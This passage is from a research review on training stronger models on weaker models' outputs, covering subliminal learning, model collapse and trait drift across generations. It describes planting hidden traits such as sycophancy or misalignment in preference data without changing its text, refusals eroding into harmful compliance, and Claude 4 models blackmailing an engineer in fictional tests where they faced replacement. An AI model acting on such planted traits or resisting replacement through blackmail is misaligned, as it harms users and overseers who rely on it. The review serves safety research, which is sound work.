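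Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a *system prompt* (instructions the model receives before the conversation) that asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

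The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same task without those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

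The habit therefore began with a reward signal, and it could have spread through the reuse of model outputs. A model rewarded for mentioning goblins mentions them more often, some of its answers go into SFT data, and fine-tuning on those answers makes the word more likely still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI did not report how much of this increase came from reused answers.

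OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

This flaw was unusually easy to fix. People noticed it because goblins are funny, and searching for a list of words was enough to find the examples. A slight tendency to recommend one kind of medical treatment over another could spread in the same way, and a word search would probably miss it.

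### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Controlled experiments can show whether a student's flaw came from its teacher. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, fine-tuned a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, had it label new data, and trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the result. They measured four properties:

- Fairness, on census data. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the measure is the gap between the shares of men and women for whom it predicts a high income.
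- Robustness to unfamiliar styles, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence after someone has rewritten it in Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack, on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.
- Privacy, on emails from the energy company Enron. The measure is how much of an email's text a model can reproduce from its opening words.

They ran each test three times. In the first run, they trained both models only for accuracy. In the second, they also trained the teacher for the property in question, and in the third they did this for the student as well. For fairness, this meant adding a penalty to the loss for each person $i$,

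$$\lambda\,(a_i-\bar a)\,f(x_i),$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, $\bar a$ is its average, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output. The penalty discourages predictions that vary with a person's sex.

| Property | Neither trained for it | Only the teacher trained for it | Both trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Student about as unfair as teacher | Both fairer, student no better than teacher | Student fairer than teacher |
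| Unfamiliar styles | Student better than teacher | Student better (75% against 72%) | Student better |
| Resistance to attack | Student better than teacher | Student improves but does not overtake teacher | Student better |
| Email text leaked | Teacher 18%, student 45% | Teacher 14%, student 44% | Teacher 14%, student 26% |

The student was more robust than its teacher even without special training, presumably because it had better general knowledge of language. But an unfair teacher's bias passed to the student, much like a systematic error, and the student became fairer when the teacher did. It became fairer than its teacher only when the researchers trained it for fairness too. The accompanying loss of accuracy was small, at most 1.5% in the fairness and attack tests.

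The student did much worse on privacy than its teacher, but it hardly inherited this flaw. It was trained on a different set of emails, and larger models memorise more of their training data. Even the larger model trained on correct data did no better on privacy than the weak teacher. Developers who have protected the teacher's private training data still have to protect any new data used to train the student.

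These models were tiny, and some results did not hold when the sizes changed. With a 70-million-parameter teacher, the student was no longer more resistant to attack than its teacher, even when the researchers trained both to resist attacks. A gap in income predictions is also a narrow measure of social bias. It provides little evidence about whether an assistant writes stereotyped stories or gives men and women different career advice.

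There is less evidence on needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues found mixed results on harmless requests, and they compared two sources of data without tracing refusals from teacher to student. A search for stock phrases can find refusals in the training data, and people or a model judge can then at least check which of the refused requests were harmless.

### Misleading cues

The bleach example involves a *spurious correlation*, a cue that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Many dangerous requests mention chemicals, so a model can learn to react to the chemical instead of the danger. Similarly, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can score well by looking at the background but then mistake a cow in the desert for a camel.

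*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when such a cue affects both the data that trained the teacher and the data it labels. The share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, is $\eta_\ell$ in the teacher's training data and $\eta_u$ in the set it labels for the student. In the paper's mathematical setup, the teacher and student can both recognise the animal, but the student's representation mixes the animal with fewer background features.

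They proved that if unusual examples make up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the set it labels ($\eta_u=\eta_\ell$), the student outperforms its teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows. Balancing the prompts is therefore not enough if the teacher judges unusual examples poorly. For instance, if 5% of the teacher's training examples were unusual, a developer might try to correct the imbalance by having it label a set in which half are unusual. The two shares would then be far apart, and the student might lose its advantage.

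Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic problems and real classification tasks, including Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They also tested a remedy in which the student, after the usual training on the teacher's labels, is retrained on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of teacher and student, without anyone having to mark which examples were unusual. However, the remedy depends on confidence being a sign of accuracy, which it isn't in the blind spots Osooli and colleagues describe.

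### Subliminal learning

A careful reader of the teacher's answers could in principle find every flaw described so far. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described one that no reader would notice. They called it *subliminal learning*, the passing of a trait from teacher to student through data that does not mention the trait. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a model a preference, for example with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
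2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal and compared it with a control student, trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

The student often picked up the teacher's preference. The researchers found the effect with code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. They also found it with *misalignment*, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, and not only with preferences for animals. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, but the student still picked up the trait. A filter that looks for references to owls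 can't help if the data contains none.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently and added politicians, actors and chess moves. In their most striking result, a control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of its answers. The student whose teacher preferred Trump did so in about 78%, after training only on numbers.

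The effect varied. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Qwen normally refused 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, but students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured a particular politician refused less often. A change in willingness to answer can therefore pass through data that contain no requests or refusals.

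Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity $h$ in roughly the same direction whatever the task. Averaged over prompts $x$, the shift is

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big].$$

This is a *steering vector*. Adding it to the activity of an ordinary copy of the model makes that copy favour cats. It also has side effects unrelated to cats, such as slightly changing which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves the side effects. The easiest way for an identical model to imitate those numbers is to learn a similar vector, which also makes it favour cats.

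When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the matching change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits students would learn. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, it did not change the model's stated preferences, and students did not learn those preferences.

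### When the student is a different, larger model

In the original experiments, traits passed mainly between copies of the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever those outputs are about. A larger model has more weights, so it can't share a starting point with a smaller one. Later work shows that this difference only partly protects the stronger student in the proposal.

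*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many small base models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. It counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
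|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak, although the largest rise between the two sizes was 44.8 points. The strongest results often took so much training that the Pythia students became worse at ordinary language, which a developer would notice.

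The researchers saw more transfer when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but learned little from the larger ones. The proposal also has a weaker model teach a stronger one. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the student can learn the preference fairly directly. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one once the researchers removed animal names from the loss. A student trained only on sampled answers does not receive these probabilities.

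Some developers unintentionally lose the protection of having a teacher and student that started from different models. NVIDIA did this when it trained a later checkpoint of Nemotron-4 on an earlier one's answers. Tang and colleagues tested such pairs and found that an early checkpoint could be a poor student but still teach later ones effectively. A teacher from a different model family would carry less risk of passing on its flaws.

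Even then, traits can pass through ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that someone can plant a trait in a preference dataset without writing or changing a word of it. They score each pair of chosen and rejected answers, $y_c$ and $y_r$, by how much a system prompt $s$ strengthens a model's preference for the chosen one:

$$w=\log\frac{p(y_c\mid x,s)}{p(y_r\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{p(y_r\mid x)}.$$

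If the model assigns both answers equal probability without the prompt, but assigns the chosen one three times the probability of the other with it, the score is $\log 3$, about 1.1. A student model then trains with DPO on only the highest-scoring pairs.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to choose 25,000 pairs from a public set of 740,000. Training on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. The researchers chose the pairs on purpose, but a weak model that filters or labels data also determines what the student learns from, so its own biases could have a similar but milder effect.

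### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most experiments on subliminal learning in open models use *LoRA*, a low-cost form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The *rank* $r$ sets the size of the correction, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

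Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from this restriction. A student with too little capacity to learn the teacher's number patterns directly may reproduce them by adopting the teacher's preference. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training on the teacher's numbers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. Removing Qwen's default system prompt for the test reduced the rate at rank 32 from 50.4% to 12.9%.

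Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models, but they interpret this differently. In their view, full fine-tuning still teaches the student a steering vector, but too weakly to change its behaviour.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, replied that the earlier studies had used one learning rate for every rank. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the best value depends on the rank. Once Feng adjusted it, the student picked up the trait well at low ranks with 10,000 examples. Higher ranks needed more data, but with 250,000 examples the student picked up the trait at every rank. Full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of examples neared a million. The student needed new number sequences, not just more training. Forty passes through the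 10,000 examples transferred the trait less strongly than two passes through 25,800.

Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA therefore seems too strong, although LoRA clearly makes it easier to produce with little data. A large developer could use as much data as Feng did, since it may fine-tune on hundreds of thousands of answers. But Feng's teacher and student were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the teacher had a single, strong preference, so the dispute about LoRA leaves open how much a larger, different student would learn. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the strong effects that Cloud and colleagues saw in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

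### Looking for a trait that nobody expects

Filters can miss a hidden trait, and attempts to detect one statistically have had discouraging results so far. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tang and colleagues found a more visible signal in small base models. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A check of number frequencies would therefore work for some models and mostly fail for others.

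*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* uses an audit method called SALVE, which is meant to describe a dataset's hidden effect in words. SALVE detected the planted traits in the preference data described above. A description is more useful than a yes-or-no test because a developer can read it and decide whether the trait matters.

When Tang and colleagues rewrote their teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger but less of it passed to the student. They conclude that developers need to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

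Tests of the student don't depend on how it acquired a trait, but they can miss the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different one, so a test for the original trait may find nothing. Nief and colleagues saw simple cases of this, in which students of wolf-loving teachers often said "wolverine" and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees.

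A student can also inherit a trait that doesn't show in its answers. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named the cat as its favourite animal for the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" had been rising from the start. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, students mentioned owls in about a fifth of their answers under Qwen's default system prompt. Without that prompt, they never mentioned owls, but a measure of their internal activity still showed the preference on every question. Developers should therefore test a student under several system prompts and check its probabilities as well as its answers.

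The most sensitive tests in these experiments compared the student with a control trained on data from a teacher without the trait. A developer who suspects a flaw could make a similar comparison by training a second student on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. This comparison works less well for a flaw that nobody suspects, because the other teacher may have it too.

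## What happens when each generation trains the next?

A model trained on a weaker model's answers can then be used to train a stronger one, as NVIDIA did over two rounds with Nemotron-4. Each student may outperform its teacher and still pass on a flaw that grows with every round, so one successful round is weak evidence that a long series will succeed.

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a verbal tic, like the goblins in OpenAI's models. If each generation multiplies the tic's frequency by $g$, its share after $n$ generations is

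$$p_n = 0.01 \times g^{\,n}.$$

If the tic grows by half each generation ($g = 1.5$), it reaches about 7.6% after five generations. If a filter removes half of the affected answers before each round, the tic instead shrinks by 25% each time ($g = 0.75$) and drops to about 0.24%. So a mediocre filter can be enough if developers know what to filter. They could easily miss the tic at first, because the first round adds only one case in a sample of 200 answers. Comparing each model with the original as well as with its predecessor would make slow growth easier to see.

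### Model collapse

Repeated training can also reduce variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Over several generations, models trained on the output of earlier models reflect the original data less accurately.

Some kinds of answer disappear even when each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, because every dataset is finite. If a kind of answer has probability $q$, the chance that it never appears among $M$ sampled answers is $(1-q)^M$. For a one-in-10,000 answer and a dataset of 10,000, that is about 37%. If it never appears, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Rare answers disappear first, and after enough rounds only one answer is left. Real networks add further errors, since they can't represent the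 data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

For an assistant, a rare case might be a question in an uncommon dialect or a medical emergency that few users describe. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups.

Researchers tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model continued every passage in the dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text in the training data, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Most of the output had become more predictable, but the later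 models also wrote some text that the original would never have produced.

### Keeping the old data

In the harshest version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the one before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the synthetic data to the original. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, each generation became worse at predicting the original stories, but when they added to it, the error stayed constant or fell.

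Accumulated datasets are also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which the data were entirely synthetic but grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Mathematics for linear regression gives the same ordering. If $c$ is the error of a model fitted once to real data, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\text{replacing: } c\,n, \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx 1.64\,c.$$

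When data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. As multiples of $c$, the errors are:

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set (approximate) | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a test on pictures of faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

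GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment. A fixed original dataset can therefore stabilise a series of models even if people didn't write it, at least when the goal is to stay close to that dataset. Under the proposal, developers could keep the first teacher's answers in every later training set. But those answers go stale, as Irpan and colleagues warned, so developers would have to update the ones that conflict with current guidelines.

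How the teacher samples its answers also matters. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when new data replaced old, less random sampling made the error rise faster. Greedy decoding can clean up a weak teacher's answers in one round, but it may reduce their variety over many rounds.

### What later work has settled

Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and counted eight definitions, some contradictory. They conclude that the catastrophic versions, in which errors grow without limit, are avoidable when new data accumulate alongside old. They also expect total collapse to take an extremely long time. In the simplest model, with $N$ equally likely outcomes and $D$ samples per round, it takes on the order of $D \log N$ rounds, or about 69,000 for 1,000 kinds of answer and 10,000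 samples. Rare answers disappear much sooner, which they consider a real threat, though they say it is unclear how much will be lost.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these findings because it counts a model as damaged if it does worse than it would have done on real data alone. It proves, for simplified models, that mixing in real data does not prevent collapse in this sense unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models are generally harmed more when the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data. The regression results above are consistent with both views: with accumulation the error stops growing, but it levels off 64% higher than with real data.

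Papers from 2026 treat the main conditions for collapse and stability as established. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes stability as dependent on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the amount of data changes between rounds.

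Most of this research is about models that learn everything from the recycled data. Under the proposal, each student starts as a new base model with its own pretraining, and only the assistant's answers pass from one generation to the next. That should protect the student's general knowledge better than its behaviour. The protection isn't complete, because Shumailov and colleagues also started each round from a pretrained model.

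Behaviour can also get worse before ordinary benchmarks show a problem. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a language model on synthetic text and measured the gap between how reliably it identified men's and women's occupations from their biographies. The gap grew from about 10 points to between 14 and 20, and it generally widened before scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell much. When the model was trained on human-written text instead, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points.

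### Repeated selection acts like a reward

Developers rarely train on everything the last model wrote. They usually keep the better answers, and Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when they do this over and over. In each round, the model produces $K$ candidates and someone picks one of them, choosing $x_k$ with probability

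$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model extended from two options to $K$. The reward $r$ stands for whatever the person choosing happens to like, and nobody has to write it down or train a model to predict it. The next model simply imitates the chosen answers. If there are many candidates and the imitation is perfect, each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

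$$p_t(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}.$$

The ideal RLHF model from the derivation of DPO has the same form, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $e^{tr}$. Selecting for $t$ rounds is therefore equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Since $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each extra round weakens that penalty without anyone choosing this. Suppose two styles of answer start out equally common, but one has a reward 0.5 higher. That style will be 1.6 times as common as the other after one round and 148 times as common after ten.

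A developer who trains no reward model can therefore still end up optimising a reward, along with any mistakes in it. If a filter slightly favours long or flattering answers, one round of training may do little harm, but ten rounds could make nearly every answer long or flattering. The proposal avoids this only if developers keep every answer, which amounts to giving each answer the same reward.

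The same selection reduces variety. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until only answers with the highest reward remain. They tested this with an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 images it produced. When they favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing mostly aeroplanes. When they favoured the images a classifier was most confident about, without targeting any class, the shares of the ten classes still became increasingly uneven. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose.

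They also proved a limit on the drift when each round mixes curated data with a fixed reference set. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of curated to reference data, the divergence from the reference distribution is at most

$$-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big), \qquad \text{provided that } \lambda<\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Under this condition, curated answers must make up less than $1/K$ of the data, where $K$ is the number of candidates each answer is chosen from. With two candidates, almost half the data can be curated, but with 200, as in ALMA, the curated share must stay below 0.5%. Drift may be modest above that limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

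Later theoretical work considers people whose preferences conflict or change. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model a company that decides which outputs to train on and a public that decides which ones to share. They prove that no such process can at once preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting point. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users come to prefer what models show them. With only curated data, whichever option has an early lead eventually takes over, but enough reference data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a little real data does not help much if the people selecting outputs are malicious.

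### Do alignment traits drift?

Few experiments have followed refusals, honesty or other alignment traits through several generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report the broadest in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a superstitious optimism, and had it answer requests for personal advice. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points as growth.

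With SFT, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Given enough data, a mystical, emotional tone lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger. The superstitious optimism grew in two runs that started from 24 examples, but almost vanished when the researchers started from 26. They repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seed for the later rounds. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats and superstition in none. Strong growth tended to ruin the answers, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. In a related test on documents instead of chat, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

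These results suggest that the growth factor in the opening illustration is usually one or less when each generation starts fresh and trains by SFT, as the proposal intends. DPO was more dangerous when Roe and colleagues kept updating the same model, each time training it to prefer its latest answers to those of the original. Traits then grew reliably, and the answers often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped this growth. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another, and they consider sycophancy a likely problem because users may prefer answers that agree with them. However, their datasets were small, and the traits they planted were much more obvious than a typical flaw.

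Hidden traits can also fade slowly. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to love owls, then passed the preference through ten generations using only number sequences, training a fresh copy of Qwen each time. The original teacher named owls in every answer, the first student in 56% and the tenth in 21%. Inside the tenth student, the preference was still more than half as strong as in the teacher. Ten generations were too few to tell whether it would ever disappear.

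Refusals did much worse when researchers kept training the same model. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained safe models to imitate their own responses to prompts with some harmless extra context. At the start, the models refused or safely answered every training prompt. In the worst cases, their compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from under a third to over 90%, while their mathematics and instruction following held up. Within the Qwen3 family, the effect was stronger in larger models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra context slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift.

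*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that a coding model became less safe after training on problems and solutions it had written itself, although the researchers found nothing in the data likely to explain the drop. The model behaved safely in 63.5% of tests after reinforcement learning and in 52.3% after SFT on self-generated data. SFT therefore does not always preserve safety better than reinforcement learning, at least for refusals.

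The evidence on honesty is weaker. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts across 54 runs. Every model included honesty as a value in most of its runs, and none adopted a value that favoured deception or power-seeking. But these results describe what the models wrote about their values, and the models' weights never changed.

In all of these experiments on traits, the models taught themselves or copies of themselves. Under the proposal, each new student would be larger or newly pretrained, and might correct some of its teacher's flaws and amplify others. Nobody has yet tracked refusals and honesty through generations of such students in a controlled experiment.

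## Does good behaviour carry over to abilities the weaker model never had?

A student that is stronger than its teacher will face situations the teacher's answers never covered. For example, an old chat model can supply thousands of polite replies, but none that show how to behave while running a company's email account alone. Good behaviour sometimes carries over to new situations, but the teacher's answers can't guarantee it, because the student could learn any of several rules that fit those answers but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

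### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose a weak teacher reviews 1,000 programs for security flaws and honestly reports every flaw it notices. It finds flaws in 400 programs and writes "I found no problems" about the other 600. Twenty of those 600 contain a subtle flaw that the student can see but the teacher can't (all of these numbers are invented). The student could learn either of two rules from the reviews:

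- Report every flaw you can find.
- Report the flaws the weak teacher would find.

A student trained on a weaker teacher's program reviews could learn to act well or to act as the teacher would. Both rules give the same answer for 980 programs, but only the second fits the teacher's reviews of the other 20, where the teacher missed flaws that the student can see. The teacher reviewed those 20 honestly, but training on its reviews still teaches the student to keep quiet about flaws it can see.

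In the mixture model of Somerstep and colleagues, a few such reviews can outweigh a strong initial preference for the first rule. Say a student following the first rule would still miss 1% of the subtle flaws, while one following the second would stay silent about 99% of them. After $n$ of these reviews,

$$\frac{P(\text{second rule})}{P(\text{first rule})}=99^{\,n}\times\text{initial odds}.$$

If the initial odds are a million to one in favour of the first rule, four reviews change them to about 96 to 1 in favour of the second. Real networks don't update this neatly, but the loss pushes them in the same direction.

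A developer could remove the 20 misleading reviews, though someone would have to spot the flaws first. Both rules would then fit the remaining 980 reviews equally well, and which one the student learned would depend on its earlier training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how much this earlier learning can matter in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

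Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of contrary data can undo such a choice. Their models picked one of five ships for a trading run. The 8,192 fine-tuning examples were equally consistent with following a charter of rules and with maximising profit. A GLM-4.5-Air model that had first trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of tests where the two motives conflicted. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, however, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

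The misleading reviews in the invented example also make up 2% of the data. Easily 2% of a weak teacher's answers could be honest coming from the teacher but dishonest coming from its student.

### Situations without examples

*Trust Functions* (2026) points out that a weak teacher's labels can leave out features of a task that the teacher cannot represent, and that the resulting errors often grow on unfamiliar data. Baines and colleagues tested a simple kind of omission by fine-tuning models on examples that demonstrated only five of the seven rules in a charter. The models learned those five reliably. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 19% of tests, or in 53% if it had first trained on documents about the whole charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two missing rules without showing anyone following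 them.

Anthropic's training of its Claude 4 models had a gap of this kind. Nearly all of the training to avoid harm used chats in which the model had no tools. In fictional tests where a model had tools and faced replacement, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to the lack of harm-avoidance training with tools. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction. If so, a student in a situation its teacher never covered might follow neither of the two rules above.

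Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller dataset reduced the failure rate to about 1%. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice without using any tools. Claude Sonnet 4, which often failed the tests itself, wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's written principles for its models. Without that revision, the rate was 19%.

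This suggests that a weak teacher might be able to explain good conduct in situations it handles badly itself. But the student here was no more capable than the teacher, and the good result depended on principles that people had written. The teacher's everyday answers would probably contain much less ethical reasoning.

### How future students may differ

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why future students may find it harder to outperform their teachers.

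First, a teacher's mistakes may become easier to imitate. Models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they might reproduce human-level answers when humans supervise them. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models. In the code-review example, a student can learn the second rule only if it can predict which flaws the teacher will miss.

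Under this proposal the teacher is a language model, which may make its mistakes harder for the student to copy than a person's, because the student has probably been trained on less text from any one model than from people. This protection could weaken as pretraining data include more text by earlier assistants, perhaps even by the teacher itself. A student that can already predict how an older assistant typically answers could copy its mistakes more easily.

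The second reason is that the desired abilities may be less well represented in the pretraining data. Many of the tasks in the 2023 experiments, such as simple science questions, resemble material on the web. Future models may acquire abilities without human examples, through reinforcement learning or other means, and those abilities may be harder to bring out.

This probably matters little for the proposal when the aim is a polite, accurate assistant, because the web contains plenty of polite, accurate answers. It matters more for, say, coordinating hundreds of AI agents on a research project, since few people have described how to do that well. Burns and colleagues did, however, get one encouraging result with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for stronger models that had learned from images without labels, and the stronger models still clearly outperformed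 AlexNet.

### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

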